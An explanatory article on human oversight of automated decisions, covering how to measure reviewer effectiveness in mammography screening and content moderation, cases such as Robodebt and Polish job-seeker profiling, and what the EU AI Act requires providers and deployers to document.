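# Human oversight of automated decisions: what regulators ask for and how to measure whether it works

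## What human oversight of automated decisions is

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person monitors a computer system that makes or recommends decisions. The person judges the system's output and can intervene when something looks wrong. Hospitals, welfare offices, banks, employers and social media companies all use such systems, which may rely on machine learning or on fixed rules written by programmers. Lawmakers often require oversight in the hope that a person will notice the system's mistakes, or will see something in an individual case that the system cannot take into account.

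The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. A company that sells software for reading mammograms is a provider, and the screening centre that buys it is a deployer. A platform that builds its own software for finding forbidden posts is both a provider and a deployer.

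A reviewer is someone, such as a radiologist, content moderator or welfare caseworker, who works for the deployer and checks the system's output. Much of the literature calls reviewers "operators", which is confusing because the AI Act uses that word for providers, deployers and other businesses. A reviewer overrides an output by rejecting or changing it.

### From output to final decision

Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 to breast screening. The screening site takes four X-ray images, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either radiologist sees something suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If they still find it suspicious, the site calls the woman back for further tests such as ultrasound or MRI, and some women go on to have a biopsy.

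*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of software in this process at 12 German sites. Suppose a radiologist using the software marks a set of images as unsuspicious. If the software rates the same images as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the worrying region marked, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it. If the radiologist looks again and accepts the alert, the case goes to the conference. If the conference agrees, the woman comes back for tests.

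The radiologist commits to a judgement before seeing the software's, which limits automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But the software also tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, so in those cases the radiologist sees the output first. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those the software left unclassified. Reading times alone can't show whether the tagged images were easier or the radiologists trusted the tag.

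Suppose a platform's software gives a social media post a high probability of breaking the rule on hate speech and places it in a queue. A moderator opens the post, sees the label, and either confirms the removal or overrides it. If nothing happens to the post until the moderator acts, the arrangement is human-in-the-loop, meaning a person must act before the output takes effect. Moderators may have only seconds to assess flagged content, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.

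Reviewing every output is expensive, so many deployers send people only the uncertain cases. A platform might automatically remove posts above a very high score, leave up those below a low one, and send the rest to moderators. In radiology this is called "decision referral". In a study by Eisemann and colleagues, the software tagged 56.7% of examinations "normal". They estimated that if nobody had read those, the sites would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without the software, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read every examination. Mistakes the system makes with high confidence never reach a person, so the arrangement depends on the system detecting its own limits, which the EDPS warns many systems can't do reliably.

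People can also review decisions after they are made. A senior moderator might recheck a random sample of last week's removals, or a radiologist might reread some of the mammograms marked normal. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the process goes wrong, but it doesn't help people whose cases fall outside it, and those inside it may already have been harmed. In an appeal, the person affected contests the decision and a reviewer looks at it afresh. Appeals work tolerably for a user who finds a post missing, but hardly at all for a woman with an undetected cancer, because she has no reason to suspect a mistake.

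Real programmes mix these arrangements. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes two Swedish designs. In the MASAI trial, software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, the software acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

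Judging whether a reviewer or a system made a mistake requires a reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer. In cancer screening, a biopsy provides this for women who have one. Women who are not called back have no biopsy, so researchers can wait to see whether a cancer appears before the next screening round (an interval cancer). Of six studies in a systematic review, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening*, four followed the women for 12 or 24 months and included interval cancers, while two counted only the cancers that screening had found. A study that excludes interval cancers misses many of the errors, so it overstates the accuracy of the person or system that read the images.

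A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but no comparable test shows whether a moderator judged a post correctly. The usual substitute is a panel of experienced people who apply the platform's written rules with more time than the moderator had. Such panels disagree, and as the EDPS points out, whether language is toxic depends partly on the community it affects.

Once there is a reference standard, four counts are enough to define the common measures. The table below shows these counts for 10,000 imaginary women.

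| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called back | 60 | 150 | 210 |
| Not called back | 20 | 9,770 | 9,790 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag (60 of 210, or 29%). Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that got one (60 of 80, or 75%). Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and use "recall" to mean calling a woman back. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom the site did not call back (9,770 of 9,920, or 98.5%). These counts are close to the interim results of MASAI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives those results as 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women, with 2.2% of women called back.

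Overall accuracy is a poor guide when what is being looked for is rare. The site in the table got 98.3% of its decisions right, but a site that called nobody back would get 99.2% right and find no cancer. Rarity also lowers precision, even for careful readers. In the group of women for whom at least one radiologist used the software, Eisemann and colleagues counted 11,603 women called back and 1,679 cancers, a precision of 14.5%.

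The same table works for posts, with "breaks the rules" in place of "cancer" and "removed" in place of "called back". The errors have different consequences, though. Most women who are called back but don't have cancer wait anxiously until a further test clears them. If a platform removes 150 permitted posts, they get no further test and stay down unless somebody appeals or an auditor finds them.

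One can fill in such a table for the software alone, the reviewer alone, or the two together, but seeing what the reviewer added requires comparing tables. Two further measures distinguish good overrides from bad ones. The catch rate is the share of the software's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of the software's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

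### Three kinds of evidence

Process evidence shows that review took place as designed. It includes job descriptions, training records, logs and review times. Examples are the reading times from the German study and a platform's log of which moderator opened a post, how long they kept it open, and which rule they cited.

Performance evidence is the measured accuracy of the person and the system working together. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the German radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. For a platform, the equivalent would be the precision and recall of moderators' final decisions, measured against an expert panel's.

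Outcome evidence is about what happens to people, such as whether fewer women fall seriously ill or die of breast cancer, how many users lose lawful posts and for how long, and how much abuse still reaches its targets.

Good evidence of one kind can't stand in for the next. Process evidence is the most likely to be misused this way because it is the easiest to collect. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial control rooms, noted that plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same problem can arise today with a mouse click. In *Meaningful human involvement*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives the example of a manager who clicks to reject a job candidate because of a low automated score. The log would record a human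 decision even though nobody weighed up the candidate.

Figures on how often reviewers agree with a system are not much more informative. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Without a reference standard, this figure can't show whether the system was right 95% of the time and the officers caught every error, or whether the officers rarely thought about its recommendations.

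Accurate decisions may come too late or change too little. If police arrest and search someone because a system picked out the wrong person, an officer may then correctly release them, but the EDPS observes that the harm has already happened. In screening, finding more cancers is a real gain in performance, but it doesn't show how much illness is prevented. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women in the German study, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have made the woman ill. The rise in invasive cancers was about 0.4 per 1,000, small enough that it could be due to chance. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) judged in *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, that AI improved the accuracy of mammography screening but that data on long-term outcomes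 were still lacking.

The inference fails in the other direction too. Good outcomes may come from a good system with an idle reviewer beside it.

### What makes oversight effective

Regulators and researchers all want oversight to be "effective", but they mean at least two things by it. In its September 2025 briefing, the EDPS calls human involvement effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", by preventing harm, promoting fairness or making decisions better and more reliable. It calls involvement "meaningful" when it is active and improves the quality of decisions, rather than being a formality. Under either definition, oversight fails if the reviewer improves nothing, even if the reviewer is well trained.

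The other approach looks at the reviewer's powers and condition. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight is effective if and only if the reviewer has four things. The first is causal power, which a reviewer lacks if the stop button doesn't work. The second is epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what to do about it. The third is self-control, which a reviewer loses if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. *Article 14* of the AI Act (European Commission edition) is also closer to this approach, since it lists what the system must enable a reviewer to do.

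The two approaches overlap. Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person would need to achieve it, and the EDPS adopts their four conditions as necessary. In practice, the approaches differ in what an inspector would check. An inspector can examine authority, training and working hours before the system has decided any cases, but checking for an effect on outcomes requires measuring them and estimating what would have happened without the reviewer.

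A moderator could have full authority, proper training, plenty of time and the best intentions, and still confirm every mistaken flag. A defender of the powers-based definition can reply that this moderator must have lacked epistemic access. That may be right, but the only way to find out is to score the moderator's decisions, so anyone using the definition ends up measuring anyway. Two of its proponents, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, have since joined a larger group whose account of oversight includes measurement. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They treat synergy, where person and system together do better than either alone, as the most demanding form of effectiveness.

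Bainbridge gave an early reason to doubt that synergy comes easily. Companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is a strange standard for judging the computer. Bainbridge called this monitoring an "impossible task". Even highly motivated people also cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Skills fade without practice, so the operator who must take over in an emergency may no longer know how. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to the same ironies four decades later,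 and Sterz and colleagues see them in medical AI, where experts end up supervising software meant to overcome their own errors.

The argument is strongest where the reviewer has only the system's output to go on. A radiologist also has the images, and can be useful without being better than the software overall, provided they miss different cancers. In the German study, the software's alerts led to cancer diagnoses in 204 women whose images a radiologist had first judged unsuspicious, and radiologists found 20 cancers among women whose images the software had tagged "normal". To find those 20, the sites called back 1,905 women (some of the radiologists had not seen the tag), so about one call-back in 95 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in seven across the whole group.

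## Why regulators, clinicians, platforms and the people affected want evidence

Regulators tend to treat human oversight as the last safeguard. The provider tests the system and removes what faults it can, and the reviewer deals with the rest. Gaube and colleagues read Article 14 of the AI Act this way, as a means of reducing risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. A regulator who overestimates how many errors reviewers correct will therefore underestimate the remaining risk. Suppose software gets one decision in 100 wrong, reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one, and a regulator accepts the software expecting reviewers to correct nine errors out of ten. That would leave one wrong decision in 1,000. If reviewers correct only two errors out of ten, one decision in 125 is wrong, and nobody will know until someone measures how many errors reviewers correct.

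Regulators also have to detect human oversight that exists only for show. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, which gives a company a reason to add a person who has no real influence on the decision. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper on these rules, quotes European guidance that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", but notes that what counts as "meaningful" is not fully settled.

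Clinicians and hospitals worry about being blamed for errors they could not have caught. In the German screening programme, a radiologist who wrongly rejected an alert would leave a record that the software had flagged the cancer. Accepting every alert would avoid this, but would send many healthy women for further tests. Figures on how often careful radiologists make each mistake would help a hospital or a court tell negligence from ordinary error.

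Patients want to know whether they will be better off. Insurers and public health services also have to decide whether the benefit is worth the cost of the software, radiologists' time and follow-up tests. Accuracy figures aren't enough to answer either question, as the extra cases of ductal carcinoma in situ in the German study show.

For platforms, the difficulty is volume. If software flags a million posts a day and moderators spend 30 seconds on each, the reviews take about 8,300 hours a day, or nearly 1,200 people on seven-hour shifts. If the software is wrong about 5% of the posts, and the moderators have a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%, they would correct 20,000 mistakes a day and introduce 19,000 new ones. The platform would be paying nearly 1,200 people to reduce the number of mistakes by 1,000 a day, while the 39,000 daily overrides in its logs would make the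 team look busy and independent-minded.

When a reviewer misses a mistake, a user may lose an account along with contacts, photographs or income, and may have no way to find out whether a person ever looked at the case. Measurement could help or hurt moderators. If those who get ten seconds per post make far more mistakes than those who get a minute, moderators can use the figures to argue for more staff. But a manager who has only the error rates could use them to discipline moderators instead.

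### Three failures

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and pursued welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, even though every report was true. About 526,000 people received debt notices.

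Before Robodebt, a compliance officer carried out each investigation by hand, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017). The Royal Commission into the scheme, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, describes officers who spoke to recipients, examined their files and used legal powers to get information from employers. Robodebt started with tax data, which recipients had to disprove or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty. Staff still worked on the scheme. Services Australia, the agency now responsible for these payments, lists an early version with "Manual Intervention" in its name.

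One former employee told the Royal Commission that colleagues at a service centre had noticed "from day one" that averaging was unfair and illegal, Riotact (2023) reported. But staff could change very little. The Commission found that the automation followed fixed business rules and was "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

The incentives also favoured raising more debts. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, former contract officers said that team leaders wanted at least 15 debts a week and that people who fell short effectively lost their jobs. The department denied setting such targets. The evidence of pressure at senior levels is firmer. The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022) reported testimony from Karen Harfield, a general manager at the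 department, that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget required more interventions.

More attentive officers could have spared some people, but they could not have fixed the scheme, because its method broke social security law. The Commission called it "neither fair nor legal", and the government repeated those words in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

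Poland's employment offices kept a person in the process for every case. From 2014, a computer program sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. The program put about a third of people in the third profile, which shut them out of most training and job programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

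The counsellors met each person face to face and could change the profile that the program suggested. By ministry figures from 2015, they had changed only 0.58% of profiles, although about half of the counsellors had used the option at least once. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, attribute this partly to the extra work and scrutiny that a change involved. A counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the screen displayed a green warning that the system registered all changes. Accepting the suggested profile required no explanation. Counsellors also had little time to reconsider a profile. Each had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after, and in December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes.

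Counsellors used their judgement mostly before the program produced its output. The list of 22 reasons why somebody might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. One counsellor would tick "too much competition" for a homeless person, and another strategy was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found that some counsellors skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. Counsellors had a good deal of influence on the results, but there was no record of it, so an auditor who looked only at overrides would conclude that they had almost none.

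Counsellors also had a financial reason to give programme places to the people most likely to find work anyway, because offices with better results received extra funds that they could pay out as staff bonuses. Although this reward concerned what happened after profiling, it gave nobody a reason to move a difficult case out of the third profile. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis for using personal data.

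An older example from medicine is the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains that a technician could trigger the fault by quickly entering a certain incorrect series of commands. The machine then released radiation while indicating that it had not, so the technician, trying to deliver the prescribed treatment, would give the dose again.

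Although the technicians were operating a machine rather than reviewing a recommendation, they were in a similar position to a reviewer with a misleading screen. They controlled the treatment and had every reason to avoid harm, but they couldn't see the fault. The only sign of it was that some patients felt pain.

### Who takes the blame

In the Therac-25 case, the manufacturer took the blame. Elish treats this as an exception and suggests it happened partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the software. More often, Elish argues, the blame falls on the person nearest to the machine, who had little power to prevent the failure. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by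 taking the force of a crash.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but by then the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. French investigators included the system's feedback and the pilots' training among the causes. American news coverage focused on the pilots and mentioned only in passing that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

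The pilots made a fatal mistake and had enough time to correct it, but Elish argues that others shared responsibility for it. The evidence comes mostly from press coverage and accident reports, so it supports a clinician's fear of public blame better than a fear of losing in court. But US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this even as autopilots have taken over most of the flying. A hospital that asks a doctor to sign off every output of a diagnostic system could create a similar mismatch between responsibility and control.

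Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses this to argue against the policies themselves. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that tell governments how people should oversee algorithms. Some forbid decisions based solely on automation, some emphasise the reviewer's freedom to disagree, and others require oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect. Judges, for example, often override recommendations to release defendants, and are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

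If that is right, requiring oversight can make things worse by persuading people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. Green's clearest example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and relying on judges' discretion let the court avoid deciding whether the program was accurate and fair enough for that.

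The requirement also moves responsibility down the hierarchy. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The Austrian employment service defended itself in a similar but milder way. It praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion".

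The evidence for the first part of this argument is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The part about blame doesn't depend on reviewers being poor, because managers who bought a bad system can use even a fairly good reviewer as an excuse. The EDPS likewise warned in 2025 that adding a person should not become a way to deflect accountability.

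### The case for better design

Many researchers accept that oversight often fails, but they conclude that when reviewers have no time, information or real power, their failure is weak evidence of what reviewers could do under better conditions.

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that help diagnose such failures: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Robodebt's officers most obviously lacked causal power, and the Therac-25 technicians lacked epistemic access. The Polish counsellors had the power, on paper, to change any profile. But Sterz and colleagues predict that a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand for lack of a good explanation. Having to justify decisions can make people more attentive, but the counsellors had to justify only changing a profile, not keeping it. Asking for a short reason in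 a random sample of both decisions would have removed that bias.

The same framework also applies to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that someone is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they meet the first three conditions. By that standard, a technician misled by the screen was not responsible for the overdose, even if they were standing next to the machine. This gives Elish's complaint a practical test. Before blaming a reviewer, one can ask what they knew, what they could have done, and whether they were in a fit state to do it.

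They also suggest practical changes, such as training reviewers on real examples of the system's errors and having them form a view before they see its output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on work design, recommends designing the job so that reviewers can see their contribution as meaningful. This is sensible, but a satisfied reviewer can still miss errors. Green is more sceptical, citing studies in which automation bias survived training and explicit instructions to check, and others in which explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more.

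Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight, rather than leaving everything to the person handling individual cases: people who check outputs in real time, people who look for patterns across many cases and can change the system, and people who enforce legal duties. Robodebt shows why one layer is not enough. An officer with one file might have noticed that one person's average was misleading, but somebody with thousands of files and the authority to stop the scheme could have seen that averaging was producing false debts in bulk.

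Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, looks at the role of the reviewer's colleagues. Professionals learn by arguing with each other, and a system that produces a confident score may discourage them from asking for a second opinion. If so, an experiment that tests a reviewer alone with the software may misjudge how reviewers perform in a hospital or welfare office, where they can ask colleagues. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, reached a compatible conclusion about the Polish system, where policy, organisation and professional norms shaped oversight along with the technology.

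The weakness in the appeal to better design is that its supporters can repeat it after every failure, because there is always something else the designers might have tried. Gaube and colleagues allow that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, but the only way to identify those situations is to set a standard in advance and test whether a well-supported reviewer meets it. The two camps are closer than they first appear, since Green does not want governments to abandon human oversight and regards how far it can improve as an open question. They disagree about what should happen in the meantime, and Green would require agencies to produce the evidence before they use the system.

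### Who should pay for proof, and when proof is beside the point

Evidence costs money to produce, and some of the organisations that would have to supply or check it are already short of staff. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk regime and regulate them through medical device law, partly to cut duplicate paperwork. Medical Device Network asked several people in the field about the proposal in March 2026, while it was still before legislators. Alexey Shiryaev of DNV, one of the companies authorised to certify devices in Europe, said that the new demands had arrived when technical standards were still emerging and certifiers' capacity was "already stretched". Christian Espinosa, who runs a cybersecurity company for device makers, doubted that certifiers in general had the skills to evaluate AI.

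These objections are reasonable criticisms of the duty's timing but weaker criticisms of the duty itself, and Shiryaev expected that building expertise would eventually improve assessments. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, supported moving the rules into medical device law but thought keeping the human oversight requirements was "completely needed". He also said that a responsible manufacturer was probably doing most of what the AI Act required before it existed. Good companies would then face only modest extra costs, at least for design and documentation. A trial that compares patients' health with and without a reviewer is far more expensive, and it is unclear from these remarks who would pay for it.

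Some of the people affected have a more basic complaint. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes how the Australian government now uses an automated program to calculate support packages for older people. An assessor meets the person and enters the data, but cannot override the result. This makes the assessor's catch rate zero, so no experiment is needed to measure it.

Human rights groups may also oppose the use of a system even when there is good evidence that its oversight works. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) recommends that states prohibit risk profiling altogether in law enforcement, migration and social security, and reserves safeguards such as transparency and effective remedies for other fields. On this view, a police force should not use risk profiling even if it proved that its reviewers caught nine errors out of ten, because the objection is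 to ranking people by suspicion at all. A hospital that buys software to read mammograms faces no comparable objection, and the share of errors its reviewers catch matters a great deal.

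## What EU law and comparable laws ask to be shown

The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep documents about the AI system, its risks and the people who supervise it. Most of these documents are process evidence. Some contain performance figures, but usually for the software alone. No provision requires anyone to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Whether a provider must also show that reviewers reduce harm depends on what "effectively overseen" means in Article 14. There are no rulings on this yet because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

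### Systems and dates

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. The first is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and scoring people for credit.

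Some of the systems that most need oversight fall outside both routes. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. Robodebt ran on fixed rules, so it would probably not have counted as AI. Software that flags social media posts usually does count, but Annex III does not list content moderation, and platforms fall mainly under the Digital Services Act.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies and governments objected that the technical standards for demonstrating compliance were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and the start date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

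According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A private bank that installs credit-scoring software in November 2027 and doesn't change the design could therefore stay outside these duties for as long as it keeps the software.

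For regulated products, the amended Act also allows the Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply where sector law protects people at least as well. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, includes the new paragraph, which gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit. Until it does, makers of medical software will not know how much of what follows applies to them on top of medical device law.

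The Commission's guidelines on classification are not final either. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended the consultation on the May 2026 draft from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. There was no public sign of adoption by early December. The final version will not bind courts and will only help a company decide whether its system is high-risk. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

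### What the provider must hold

Suppose a company sells credit-scoring software to a bank, where a loan officer reviews each low score before the bank refuses a loan. The company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the loan officer is the reviewer.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the company to begin by identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must first remove risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and then control those it cannot remove, usually with human review. It must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The risk assessment is process evidence and the test results are performance evidence, though a company could run every test without involving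 a human reviewer such as a loan officer.

Article 11 requires the company to put all this in a technical file and keep it up to date. *Annex IV* (European Commission edition) lists the contents, which include the test procedures, the metrics, test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. The file must also contain an "assessment of the human oversight measures needed". A company can write this assessment without watching anyone use the software, so an inspector may find good arguments that loan officers should notice bad scores but no evidence of whether they do.

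Under Article 12, the software must be able to log events automatically. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify whether the log must show what the reviewer did, so a log might record an applicant's score but not whether the loan officer opened the application. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the log must identify the people who verified the match. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends that every system record both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. Recording both takes little work if it is built in at the start. If a provider leaves it out, nobody can later calculate how often reviewers overrode the system or how often they were right to do so.

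The company must also give the bank instructions for use. *Article 13* (European Commission edition) requires these to state the system's tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, the oversight measures, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't set a number. The accuracy figures measure the software's performance, so a bank told that the software identifies 80% of future defaulters still doesn't know how its loan officers will respond to the scores.

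After the sale, Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file. A company that asked its customers for records of overrides and later repayments could learn a good deal about reviewers. Refusals would be harder to assess, because an applicant who is refused has no loan to repay. The Act does not specify that the plan must cover reviewers, so a company might track only the software's error rate.

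### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 lists five things the provider must enable a reviewer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each one can be documented or tested with people, and the two methods can produce very different results.

The first is to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies. The obvious way to document this is to record who attended which training course. To test that understanding, an assessor could ask loan officers which applicants the software tends to get wrong, perhaps self-employed people with irregular incomes, and compare their answers with the known error rates.

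The second is to "remain aware" of automation bias. Taken literally, this is a weak requirement, because a loan officer can explain automation bias and still accept every score. AESIA reads the provision as a reminder that final responsibility lies with the people who use the system, which is close to the arrangement Elish warned about. But AESIA also proposes testing whether reviewers notice errors. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test reviewers before launch. In AESIA's example, an insulin pump's software proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

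The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. Loan officers need to know, for example, whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment or of default. This is easy to test, so providers can reasonably be expected to test it.

The fourth is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Checking the software's permissions would be enough to show that the Australian assessors who could not change a support package fail this requirement. Poland's counsellors would pass the same check, although they changed fewer than one profile in 100. To find out whether reviewers can override in practice, an inspector would have to look at how long an override takes, how much explanation it requires, and how managers treat people who override often.

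The fifth is to intervene in the system or stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar. An inspector can check that the button works by pressing it. But a bank's staff won't dare to stop its credit-scoring software unless the bank has people who can process applications by hand.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person rejects 60% of false matches and they judge independently, both accept a false match 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the second person sees the first one's answer and always follows it, the figure is 40%, the same as with one person. Requiring two people to agree also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, two people judging independently reject nearly 10% of them.

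The log would show two names in both cases, so finding out which figure applies requires testing the pair with false matches. EU or national law can also exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from the rule as disproportionate. These are the settings where a wrong match can lead to an arrest, as it did in Detroit.

### What the deployer must hold

The bank's main duties are in *Article 26* (European Commission edition). It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The bank's evidence that it has met these duties would be almost all process evidence: job descriptions, training records, incident reports and logs.

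Deployers must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Banks keep theirs with the records that financial law requires. An employer using software to rank job candidates, however, might delete its logs after six months, before anyone knows how well the new staff perform. A deployer that wants performance evidence later will often need to keep logs longer than the minimum, though data protection law may limit how long it can.

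An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that spend weeks debating whether they are a provider or a deployer, then stop before gathering evidence. The harder task is to show how each system is used, monitored and logged, and how staff escalate problems.

*Article 27* (European Commission edition) also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people for credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Our bank would have to describe who might be harmed, how it will implement human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It would then have to send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.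 A private company that buys recruitment software normally doesn't have to do this assessment.

This assessment is also process evidence. The bank carries it out before using the system, so it can only describe how oversight is supposed to work there, unless it draws on a pilot or another deployer's experience. The bank must update the assessment if something changes, but the Act does not require the bank to check whether the loan officers did what the assessment described.

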